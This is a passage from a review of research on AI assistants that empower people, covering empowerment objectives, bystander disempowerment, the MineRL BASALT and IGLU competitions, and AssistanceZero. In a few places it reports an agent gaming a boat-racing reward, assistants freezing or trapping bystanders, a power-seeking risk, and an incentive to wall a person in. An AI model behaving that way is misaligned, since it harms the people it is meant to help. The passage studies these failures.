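| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
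| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Infers the goal from every possible cell | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |
| Maximizes the variance proxy | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.10) | 100% (1.91) |

The goal-inferring assistant failed when it put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, so the assistant learned nothing more about where she wanted to go. The empowerment assistant avoided this failure but was slower. Inferring the goal was clearly better when the list of goals was short and correct.

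Du and colleagues then tested the proxy in Lunar Lander, a video game in which a player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls. It had no access to the landing site's location, but it had a record of the player's last 20 inputs. Its training reward still depended on landing at the right site, so it combined empowerment with an incentive to infer the goal.

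One simulated pilot chose a wrong action 30 per cent of the time. It landed successfully in 11.6 per cent of games when flying alone, 8.5 per cent with an ordinary copilot, and 30.7 per cent with a copilot that also received the empowerment bonus. The two copilots did about equally well with a pilot that kept repeating its previous action.

Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot. The empowerment copilot raised their average success rate from 17 to 33 per cent (p < 0.0001), mostly by slowing and steadying the spacecraft. Players agreed more strongly that it made parts of the task easier. They also rated it higher for control, 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Some players noticed that the extra stability came with less control over the side thrusters.

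### Influence over many steps

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, looked for a method that would work in larger worlds, where random simulations cover too few of the possible futures. They also changed what the assistant measures. Channel capacity assumes that the person uses her actions in the most influential way possible. Effective empowerment measures the influence she has when she behaves as she actually does:

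E(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γ^t · I(a_t^H; s⁺ | s_t) ], summed over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here s⁺ is a state a random number of steps after t, about ten on average when γ = 0.9. The sum rewards the assistant for increasing the person's influence now and for helping her reach situations where her actions will matter.

The assistant estimates this influence by contrastive learning, which trains networks to tell true pairs from false ones:

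1. One network encodes the current state and both players' actions as a list of numbers.
2. Another encodes the same state and the assistant's action, but leaves out the person's action.
3. A third encodes a later state.
4. Training increases the match between each of the first two codes and the code of a state that really came later, and reduces their match with later states from other examples.
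5. The assistant's reward is the match that includes the person's action minus the match that leaves it out.

Apart from a constant, this difference estimates the logarithm of how much more likely the person's action made the later state. Suppose a state has a probability of 0.4 after the person steps right, but 0.1 on average over all the actions she might have taken. The ratio is 4, so the assistant gets a reward of 2 bits if that state follows. If boxes surround her and her choice makes no difference, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. The method doesn't need a list of goals or a simulator that predicts each action's effect, but the assistant has to observe the person's actions.

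Myers and colleagues also connected effective empowerment to reward. For a long enough horizon, they state that:

√E ≤ (β/e) · J

J is the person's expected reward averaged over all the reward functions she might have, β is her Boltzmann rationality, and e is about 2.718. If β equals e, an effective empowerment of 0.25 would guarantee an average reward of at least 0.5 out of 1. The result assumes that her possible rewards are spread evenly over all states and that every state is reachable.

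Even if the theorem holds, it implies little about any one person, because it averages over goals she doesn't have. It also gives only a lower bound, so an assistant could raise empowerment while her actual reward fell. The proof also appears to have a gap. One of its lemmas shows that a person's choices reveal at most (β/e)² about her reward when values lie between 0 and 1. A later step tightens this limit by multiplying it by the square of her expected value, which the lemma doesn't justify. The theorem therefore serves better as motivation for the method than as a guarantee.

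The experiments give stronger support. On Du and colleagues' grid with two blocks, the new method learned more slowly than AvE but reached a similar reward. With five, seven or ten blocks, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Planning ahead mattered too, since a version that maximized only immediate influence did far worse.

Myers and colleagues also used Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together in a small kitchen. A network trained to imitate human players filled the person's role. The table gives the average rewards in three kitchens.

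| Kitchen | New method | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method performed best in every kitchen. But the reward-inferring assistant did no better than a random one in two kitchens and much worse in the third, so this result doesn't show that empowerment is better than good goal inference. Myers and colleagues did not test their assistant with real people.

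In one Overcooked game, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another. A second pot was nearly full, but the assistant used the same pot as its partner because that increased the effect of the partner's action. This helps if the partner has a reason for choosing the empty pot, but filling the other one might have produced a soup sooner.

### Stopping a code suggestion at the right point

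Programmers who use coding assistants often accept a long suggestion because it starts well, then have to repair the part where the assistant guessed wrong. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to write the predictable part of a program and stop before the programmer's next real choice.

Empower starts with finished programs. It cuts each one at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely the actual continuation is. It keeps the longest initial part of that continuation whose total probability is above 2^(−η), then trains the assistant to produce that text and stop. η sets how much uncertainty is acceptable.

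For example, suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.30, each given what came before. The first three together have a probability of 0.90, and all four have a probability of 0.27. With η = 0.32, the threshold is about 0.80, so the training example ends after the third piece. With η = 4, the threshold is about 0.06, so the training example includes the fourth.

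The link to empowerment is an upper limit. A person's next piece of text can't reveal more about the rest of the program than the uncertainty about that piece:

I(next text; later text) ≤ H(next text)

If the next piece is almost certain, the person gives up very little influence by letting the assistant write it. But an unpredictable choice may also be unimportant. For example, two programmers may name the same variable differently without changing what the program does. The rule can therefore stop a suggestion earlier than necessary. It also covers only the immediate choice, whereas Myers and colleagues' version adds up influence over many steps.

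Ellis and colleagues trained their assistants on 4,138 programming problems, using one attempted solution to each by Google's Gemma 3 model. They then used Gemma to simulate a programmer on 554 new problems. Empower raised the programmer's success rate by an average of 192 per cent over a baseline fine-tuned on ordinary continuations. Because Gemma also wrote the training programs, the assistant may have learned Gemma's habits, but Empower also beat the baseline when a Llama model simulated the programmer.

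In the human study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was a Llama model trained with Empower (η = 4), and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
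|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletions were statistically significant. Sixty-one per cent of participants found Empower's suggestions more relevant, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.24). Empower's acceptance rate was 31 per cent higher in relative terms, but because it made fewer suggestions, people accepted only about 17 from it, compared with 21 from the other assistant. The study is good evidence that people liked shorter and less frequent suggestions, but weaker evidence for the empowerment rule itself, because the other assistant had no training in when to stop. Ellis and colleagues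 tested only competition problems, and they note that everyday programming may need a better way to estimate what someone will write next.

### When more options do not help

More influence isn't always more useful. A control panel that can produce 1,024 different patterns of coloured lights gives a hungry person 10 bits of empowerment, while a panel with four buttons that bring whichever of four meals she wants gives her only 2. An assistant maximizing empowerment would choose the lights for her, even though the meals are more useful. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that such an assistant can make this kind of mistake, and that the gap can be arbitrarily large.

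Effective empowerment partly solves this problem, because lights that she never uses add nothing to it. But it is also zero when her behaviour is completely predictable, even if nothing is in her way. If she always walks straight to the same door, the assistant can predict her next step from where she is standing, so her action provides no new information.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose counting the goals that a person could achieve instead:

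I_h = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over the possible goals g

C(g) is the probability that she would reach goal g if she tried, with a discount for delay. The suggested value, ζ = 2, favours reliable options. For example, four goals she is certain to reach give 2 bits, while four she would reach half the time give 0. An assistant using this measure still doesn't have to infer her goal, but it needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them, which brings back some of the difficulties that empowerment was meant to avoid.

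Keeping options open can also conflict with what someone wants. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child. This limits where they can go on holiday, but an assistant should not try to stop them. In Lunar Lander, when the empowerment bonus was too large, the copilot favoured steady hovering so strongly that it sometimes prevented landing. Du and colleagues kept the bonus small and suggested combining empowerment with goal inference. In the pie example, such an assistant could make the crust while the flavour was still unknown, then add cherries once Alice asked for them. Empowerment alone would give it no reason to add the cherries, because doing so rules out the other two pies.

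Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to increase its own empowerment would seek power. They argue that their method avoids this risk because it focuses on helping people. Myers and colleagues point out that someone could reverse the sign of the empowerment objective to weaken political opponents.

### Other people in the same space

An assistant that empowers its user can take control away from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to small grid worlds with movable boxes. They counted the bystander as disempowered if her actions had less influence with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. Each row of the table covers 100 randomly generated layouts.

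| What the assistant could do | Disempowered bystander when it maximized the user's empowerment | Disempowered bystander when it pursued the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the empowerment assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stayed on top of the goal for the rest of the game. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left her there because freeing her wouldn't help its user.

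The goal-directed assistant also had this problem, and it was much worse than the empowerment assistant when it could freeze people. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. When the empowerment assistant estimated its user's future options, it already assumed that the bystander would move randomly, so it had less reason to stop her.

Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximized the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this increased her empowerment in 52 per cent of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The sum gave both people equal weight, but they say there is no objectively correct way to choose the weights.

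Heitzig and Potham's formula gives more weight to people with little power:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I_h), summed over the people h

With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined score of 1. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, the score falls to about 0.68, although the total is still 4 bits. An assistant using this score would therefore have a reason to free the trapped bystander, even if that left its user somewhat worse off. Heitzig and Potham analyzed the likely effects in simplified situations and left experimental tests to a companion paper.

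## Minecraft competitions without reward functions, 2021 to 2023

Most of the assistants described so far worked in worlds where a program could check whether the person had got what she wanted, for example by counting soups or looking for plates on the right table. People also want things that are hard to check this way, such as a house that suits the rest of the village. In 2021 and 2022, researchers held two Minecraft competitions on such tasks, called MineRL BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks). Teams received a short written description of each task and recordings of people doing it, but no reward function.

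Rohin Shah led the 2021 competition. His fellow organisers included Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, who had all co-written the 2016 paper on CIRL. Their proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021), argued that developers usually treat a reward function as the full definition of good behaviour, when it is only flawed evidence of what they want. It gave the example of an agent that was trained to score points in a boat-racing game and learned to circle forever collecting bonuses, never finishing the race.

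They also thought that existing tests made learning from people look easier than it was. In many Atari games, an agent that does the wrong thing dies or gets stuck, so it can learn much of the goal from the game itself. Agents that only seek out new situations can score well there without seeing a reward. Minecraft players pursue many goals, so an agent can learn less about any particular task just by surviving.

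### Four tasks that resist a coded reward

In 2022, the teams had to build agents for these tasks:

- FindCave: look around for a cave and end the game once inside it, without digging down from the surface (3 minutes).
- MakeWaterfall: build a beautiful waterfall in the mountains, move to a good viewpoint, and end the game while looking at it, which counts as taking a picture (5 minutes).
- CreateVillageAnimalPen: build a pen with a gate next to a village house and get at least two animals of one kind into it, without harming the village (5 minutes).
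- BuildVillageHouse: build a house in the style of the village and in a suitable place, without harming the village, then look around slowly to show it (12 minutes).

A reward that covers part of each task is easy to write. But an agent rewarded for emptying its water bucket might pour the water over the nearest ledge and take a picture of a dirt bank. An agent rewarded for standing near two cows inside a fence could walk up to a pen that the villagers had already filled, without building anything. A reward for resembling the other houses would favour an exact copy, but the organisers preferred slight variations in the same style.

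The rules made it even harder to code a reward. Teams could not extract hidden information from the game, even during training, because a real-world designer has no access to the full state of the world either. So a program that rewarded waterfalls would first have to recognise one in an image.

### Turning comparisons into ratings

The organisers used human judges instead. Each judge read the task description, watched videos of two agents attempting the task from the same starting point, and chose the better attempt or declared a draw. The TrueSkill rating system then converted thousands of these judgements into scores.

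A TrueSkill rating consists of a mean, μ, and an uncertainty, σ. The system assumes that an agent performs somewhat better or worse from one match to the next. Leaving draws aside, the probability that agent A beats agent B is:

P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(2s² + σ_A² + σ_B²) )

Here s is how much performance varies, about 4.17 points in the usual settings, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. Suppose A has a rating of 28 and B has 24, each with an uncertainty of 0.7, which was typical in 2021. The 4-point gap divided by 5.98 is 0.67, so A should win about 75 per cent of the time. With a 1-point gap, A should win 57 per cent of the time.

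The system also updates both ratings after each match. If B beats A in this example, B gains about 0.10 points and A loses the same amount. If A wins, as expected, the ratings change by only about 0.03. A newcomer starts with an uncertainty of about 8.3, so a single win over an agent with the same rating would raise the newcomer's rating by more than 5 points.

To combine the four tasks, the organisers subtracted the average rating on each task from each agent's rating and divided the result by the standard deviation of the ratings or by 1, whichever was larger. They then averaged each agent's four scores. Dividing by at least 1 stops tiny differences from deciding the competition when all the agents behave almost identically, but it also means that a one-point gap on the leaderboard doesn't correspond to a fixed chance of winning. As the organisers pointed out, the scores depend on which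 agents took part, so scores from different years aren't directly comparable.

### The 2021 results

About 300 people registered for the first competition, and ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, reported these scores for the top three teams and for a baseline that the organisers had trained by behaviour cloning:

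| Team | Main method | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | Scripts and imitation | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 |
| obsidian | Imitation | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| NotYourRL | Imitation | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Baseline | Behaviour cloning | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.21 |

The baseline learned to walk towards waterfalls but rarely made one. People pour water only once or twice in a demonstration, so pouring made up a tiny fraction of the training data.

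KAIROS avoided this problem by writing the important steps by hand. The team labelled about 82,000 images and trained a network to recognise things such as caves, mountains and animals. A hand-written program used the network's output to choose the next step. Another network, trained to navigate by imitating people, took the agent to a good spot, and scripts carried out much of the rest of the task.

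The obsidian team used almost no task-specific rules. It trained agents with IQ-Learn, a form of inverse reinforcement learning that learns the value of each action from demonstrations. The agents' network had a memory, which helped them stay near the waterfall they had made until they took the picture.

NotYourRL came closest to learning from human judgements. The team planned to train a reward model on people's preferences between short clips, as in RLHF, but ran out of time to collect them. Instead, it generated preferences with simple rules that ranked human clips above agent clips, agent clips above random ones, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these preferences with more than 80 per cent accuracy, but training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent, and the team left this training out of its final entry. The reward model may have learned to recognise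 human play without learning much about what makes a good waterfall or animal pen.

None of the top teams used human feedback during training, although the organisers had offered up to ten hours of it. The top three scores were so close that Shah and colleagues thought a second evaluation might have ranked the teams differently. On the house task, all agents scored between −0.12 and 0.18. The organisers must have divided by 1 to get scores that close together, so these are ordinary TrueSkill points, and the whole range is smaller than the typical uncertainty in one agent's rating. Even on the cave task, meant to be the easiest, the best agents succeeded far less often than people.

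### Learning to play from online videos

Before the second competition, OpenAI released a model that already knew how to move around in Minecraft. There are huge numbers of Minecraft videos online, but they don't record which keys the player pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, found a way to fill in the missing actions:

1. They paid people to play while a program recorded the screen, the keyboard and the mouse. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings.
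2. They trained a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it. On recordings it had not seen, it identified 90.6 per cent of key presses correctly.
3. This network labelled about 70,000 hours of online video with the actions it inferred.
4. A second network learned by behaviour cloning to predict the next action using only past frames, so that it could play the game itself.

The first network has a much easier task than the second. If a tree trunk loses a block and the player now has a log, the player was almost certainly hitting the tree. Predicting that action in advance requires guessing whether the player wants wood. The first network therefore needed about a hundredth as much data as behaviour cloning.

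Without further training, the second network could chop down trees, swim and hunt animals. It still played poorly, making an average of 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Other researchers could adapt it to a particular task. Baker and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train it to craft diamond tools, which takes a skilled person more than 20 minutes.

For BASALT, the organisers provided the VPT model and a new baseline fine-tuned on demonstrations of each task. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reported that all the agents in 2022 could navigate the world, and differed mainly in how well they placed blocks and whether their actions formed a coherent plan. Judges called a draw in 28 to 44 per cent of comparisons, depending on the task, compared with 80 per cent the year before. Better agents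 may have made the judges' choices easier, but the organisers had also changed the judges from a small group of contractors to 65 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs.

The ability to move was not enough to finish the longer tasks. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) attributes some of the fine-tuned model's failures to its short memory of what it had seen, which made long plans hard to carry out. For example, an agent that forgets where it started the first wall would have difficulty placing the other three.

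### Rules, imitation and feedback in 2022

The second competition attracted 446 people in 63 teams. The organisers also recorded two expert players and an agent that acted at random. The table includes the top three teams and the two prize-winning teams that used preference learning.

| Agent | Main method | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
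| Human 1 | | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp | Scripts, image recognition and VPT | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | Copying similar demonstrations | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite | Modified behaviour cloning | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Baseline | VPT with behaviour cloning | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation and preferences | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
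| KABasalt | Imitation and preferences | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random | | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp won with a design similar to the one KAIROS had used in 2021. The team noticed that every task involved walking around, finding a target and doing something there. VPT handled the walking, and image-recognition networks detected caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. Scripts did most of the building, with separate routines for pillars, walls and doors. The team therefore supplied much of the understanding of the task by working out the steps and writing them into the program.

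UniTeam's agent searched the demonstrations for the moment most like its current situation, then copied what the person did next. It searched again when the two situations became too different, or after 128 steps (about six seconds). The voggite team gave rare but important actions more weight in training and wrote rules for what should follow them, such as climbing down to take the picture after pouring the water.

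KAIROS, which won in 2021, switched to a method that combined imitation with a reward model trained on people's preferences between videos of its agent. It finished ninth of the eleven teams on the leaderboard, slightly below the baseline. KABasalt, which also tried to learn from preferences, finished eleventh. Both teams won research prizes because the advisers wanted ambitious ideas and sometimes preferred them to high scores.

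Scripts and imitation clearly won, but this is only weak evidence that human judgements are a poor way to train agents. For the final check, a team's code had to train agents for all four tasks within four days, on one older graphics processor, with at most ten hours of human feedback. KABasalt spent much of its effort making VPT compatible with existing reinforcement learning software. Neither team submitted a second entry without preferences, so the leaderboard can't show whether the preferences helped or hurt. The organisers also counted demonstrations and any other information about what the designer wants as "feedback". By that definition, all the leading teams learned from human feedback, but the most successful ones didn't learn from people's judgements of the agent's own behaviour.

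In *BASALT*, an online discussion of the benchmark, one of the organisers predicted that hand-written rules wouldn't be enough unless designers spent a very large amount of time on them. Another participant replied that he could imagine making a waterfall without machine learning. GoUp's result gives some support to both views. Its rules beat every other entry, but it scored further below the weaker human player (1.44) than above the baseline (1.05).

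The judges' answers to more detailed questions show where GoUp fell short. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) released 3,049 comparisons in which judges also rated qualities such as the choice of location, the quality of the picture and how human-like the player seemed. GoUp came closer to people in how often it made a waterfall than in how well it placed or photographed the waterfall. An automatic test for falling water would have missed most of the difference between GoUp and people. In the cave task, GoUp was reasonably good at reaching places where caves were likely, but it often failed to find one, perhaps because its image-recognition network missed them.

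### Newer agents

Milani and colleagues published the dataset so that researchers could compare new agents with the 2022 entries without repeating every comparison. They still asked for human judges in the final evaluation, although the 2022 judgements cost nearly $15,000.

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) tests a newer system, Mirror, on two of the tasks from the same starting points as in 2022, but with fixed criteria instead of judges. An agent passes the cave task if it enters a cave or ravine. It passes the waterfall task if it places water and has the waterfall in view at the end. These criteria are easier to apply consistently, but an agent can pass the waterfall task with an ugly waterfall.

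Other recent work uses different tasks. *OpenHA* (2025) measures success rates on more than 800 tasks involving movement, menus and combat, while *MineCEraft* (2026) uses automatic rules to grade structures that language models build from written instructions. The gap between agents and human players in 2022 is therefore poor evidence of how well current agents would do on the original tasks. Good results on the newer tests also don't show that an agent can satisfy a human judge.

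### A hard goal without a partner

BASALT's tasks have goals that are hard to specify, but BASALT isn't an assistance game. There is no person in the world with the agent who could answer its questions or show what she wants by starting the work herself. The agent's designers know the task before they write any code, and in the 2020 comparison's terms, all the learning about the goal happens before the agent starts to act. The agent therefore can't find out, for example, that someone would rather have sheep than cows in her pen.

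In the building game used by Laidlaw and colleagues, by contrast, a program can check every block against the blueprint, but the assistant can't see the blueprint and has to learn about it from a partner. Shah and colleagues had hoped that BASALT would eventually lead to something similar, with agents that join a public Minecraft server, infer what large project people are working on, and help with it.

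Two other competitions, called IGLU (Interactive Grounded Language Understanding), did include a partner who knew the goal. They also took place in 2021 and 2022, in a simplified block world based on Minecraft. One player, the architect, sees a target structure, describes it in a chat, and can watch the other player, the builder, place the blocks. The builder may ask for clarification. *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (2022) describes the first competition's data, which included 163 building tasks and 126 clarifying questions.

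This is close to an assistance game in which the human's actions only convey information. The target structure corresponds to θ. The conversation can continue while the builder works, so the builder can place the blocks it is sure about before asking about the rest, like the robot that makes the crust before asking about the filling.

*IDAT* (2024) explains that the competitions' organisers divided the problem of asking questions into when to ask and what to ask, and expected the assistant to ask whenever an instruction was ambiguous. By contrast, an assistant in an assistance game, like the pie-making robot, asks only if the answer is worth the delay, so it may act on an ambiguous instruction when a mistake is unlikely and easy to fix.

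In 2021, a program evaluated the agents automatically, either by running them in the block world or by giving them recorded messages, depending on the part of the competition. A system given recorded messages can predict when a person would ask a question, but it can't get an answer to a new question and use it to build. The architect also never places a block, so the builder learns only from what she writes and never has to work around someone building in the same space.

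## AssistanceZero: planning in a Minecraft building game

In the Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG), the person and the assistant build on the same plot with the same tools. They can't talk, so the assistant has to learn about the blueprint from what the person places and breaks. Laidlaw and colleagues designed the game so that a university lab would have enough compute to train agents in it, even though it has a huge number of possible houses. They first tried PPO, the algorithm that had worked for assistive bandits, and got assistants that built almost nothing. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, predicts the blueprint and the person's next move, then plans with both predictions. Its assistant built about a quarter of each house.

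### The plot, the blueprint and the reward

The plot is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Each of the 1,100 cells holds one of ten kinds of block, including air. At each step, a player can move one cell in any of six directions, place or break a block, or do nothing. A game ends when the house is complete or after 1,500 steps.

There are 23,107 possible actions. Placing a block accounts for 11,000 of them, because the player has to choose both a cell and a kind of block. There are also 11,000 ways to hand a block to the other player, 1,100 ways to break a block, and seven ways to move or stay still. Most of these actions are impossible at any given moment, since players have a limited reach and can't break air. Handing over blocks is useful only in a version of the game where players collect their own materials. Laidlaw and colleagues gave both players unlimited blocks instead, which makes the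 assistant's job harder because it can't help just by fetching supplies.

Minecraft runs too slowly for the millions of steps that training takes, so the researchers wrote a simplified copy that runs about 100 times as fast. The copy can also connect to the real game, so people can play with a trained assistant. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* presented a public demonstration that follows the same setup, but Gensyn no longer maintains it.

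The blueprints come from CraftAssist, a 2019 research project on Minecraft assistants that asked people to build any house they liked. A blueprint has to leave a one-cell gap on every side of the plot, so houses can be at most 9 × 8 × 8 cells. Many of the original houses were bigger, and Laidlaw and colleagues shrank those that were up to twice the allowed size. They trained assistants on one set of houses and tested them on another.

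The figure of 10^400 possible goals is a count of conceivable blueprints rather than houses in the data. A space of 9 × 8 × 8 has 576 cells, which ten kinds of block could fill in 10^576 ways, so the published figure is on the low side. Almost none of these arrangements would look like a house. Collections of real Minecraft houses are much smaller. For example, *Order-Aware Generative Modeling Using the 3D-Craft Dataset* (2019) introduced a related collection of 2,500 houses.

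Identifying one of 2,500 known houses takes about 11 bits of information, while identifying one of 10^400 equally likely blueprints takes about 1,329 bits. The assistant's problem lies between the two. It is harder than picking out a training house, because the test houses aren't among them. It is easier than searching all the blueprints, because the assistant can learn regularities that most houses share, such as walls that follow the edge of the floor, and these rule out almost all of the 10^400 arrangements.

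The reward depends on the edit distance d(s, θ), which is the smallest number of placements and breaks that would turn the current grid s into the blueprint θ. When a step changes the grid from s to s′, both players receive:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

A correct placement or break therefore earns +1 and an incorrect one earns −1. Laidlaw and colleagues printed the two distances in the opposite order, which would penalise correct actions, but their description of the rewards matches the formula given here.

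Without discounting, the rewards over a whole game add up to the total reduction in distance. It doesn't matter which player places a block, and there is no separate penalty for wasting the person's time. The assistant is useful because it makes rewards come sooner. With a discount factor of 0.95, delaying a reward by about 14 steps halves its value. If the assistant finishes the roof while the person is working on the walls, the pair earns the points for the roof sooner.

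### Why PPO learned to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues modelled the human with a fixed policy, trained by behaviour cloning on recordings of people building. They then trained assistants with PPO.

It is difficult to judge the assistant's actions because the reward is shared, so the total that follows an action also includes whatever the simulated human earns. As a hypothetical example, suppose a block has a 60 per cent chance of being right, which makes placing it worth +0.2 on average, and the human's rewards over the same period have a standard deviation of 3. The assistant would have to try the placement about 1,000 times before its average result was two standard errors above zero. Without the human's rewards in the total, about 100 attempts would be enough.

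If the assistant places a block at random, with a 5 per cent chance of being right, the placement is worth −0.9 on average. Even with the human's rewards mixed in, about 45 attempts would show that random placement loses points. An untrained assistant acts more or less at random, so it learns that building loses points long before it can learn which blocks would gain them. Once it has stopped building, it gets few further chances to learn this.

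Laidlaw and colleagues give a similar explanation. They add that the reward is even noisier because the games are long and even a sensible guess about the blueprint will sometimes be wrong. PPO has to learn both what the house looks like and how to act on that information from this noisy reward alone.

Each assistant played 1,000 games with the same simulated human. In the table below, each row for PPO keeps the changes from the rows above it.

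| Assistant | House completed | Human's placements and breaks | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Reward only for the assistant's own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| Extra training to choose the right kind of block | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

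With AssistanceZero, the human took 21 per cent fewer actions than when working alone, and the pair completed more of the house. At the human's solo rate, completing the same 79.8 per cent would have taken about 225 actions, so the like-for-like saving is closer to 30 per cent.

Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions removes the noise that comes from the human's rewards, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that training this way no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous. The shared reward counts a correct block equally whoever places it, whereas under the changed reward the assistant can no longer earn the point for a block once the person has placed it. The assistant therefore has an incentive to stop her from building, for example by walling her in, and do the work itself. They don't report that any assistant did this. The PPO assistants may have been too weak to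 learn it, but a more capable assistant trained this way could score well while being a poor partner.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tried 21 combinations of settings for PPO. The best is the one in the table that built 7.2 per cent, and no other built more than 3 per cent. One assistant scored −14.4 per cent, meaning it did more damage than useful work, and the pair completed less of the house than the human did alone. The setup that built 3.5 per cent in the table appears again among these combinations with a score of 0.0, so PPO's results may vary by a few points between training runs, which is small compared with the gap to AssistanceZero.

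Some of these combinations also trained the PPO network to predict the blueprint, but this didn't help. The best version without memory built 7.2 per cent of the house, but only 2.8 per cent when it also had to predict the blueprint. An assistant can therefore predict the goal and still fail to act on that prediction. In these versions, predicting the blueprint was a side task, and PPO never used the prediction to calculate the value of an action.

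### Predicting the house and the partner

AssistanceZero builds on AlphaZero, a DeepMind algorithm from 2017 that learned to play chess and Go better than any human. AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network suggests promising moves and estimates how good each position is, and the search uses this output to simulate possible continuations. The network is then trained to predict the moves selected by the search, which improves its later suggestions.

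This works for chess because the rules are built into the program, so it can calculate the position after any move and recognise a checkmate. An assistant in MBAG can't simulate the game so easily, because the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on a blueprint the assistant can't see. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learns to predict rewards and future positions. But it assumes that the player can see everything relevant and that each move has only one possible result, and neither is true in MBAG.

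*Scalably Solving Assistance Games* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper, first presented a solution and reported results with simulated humans. AssistanceZero learns to predict the human's actions and the rewards, and uses those predictions in its search.

Its neural network takes in the grid, the players' positions and inventories, and the time. For each cell, it also receives the identity of the last player who placed or broke a block there. This allows it to distinguish the person's work, which is evidence about the blueprint, from the assistant's own guesses. The network is recurrent, so it can also store information from earlier in the game. It has four outputs, which Laidlaw and colleagues call heads:

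- The policy head gives a probability for each action that the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the total discounted reward from here on.
- The goal head gives, for every cell, a probability for each of the ten kinds of block in the blueprint.
- The human-action head gives a probability for each action that the person might take next.

The goal head needs only 11,000 numbers, ten for each of the 1,100 cells, instead of a separate probability for each of the 10^400 possible house blueprints.

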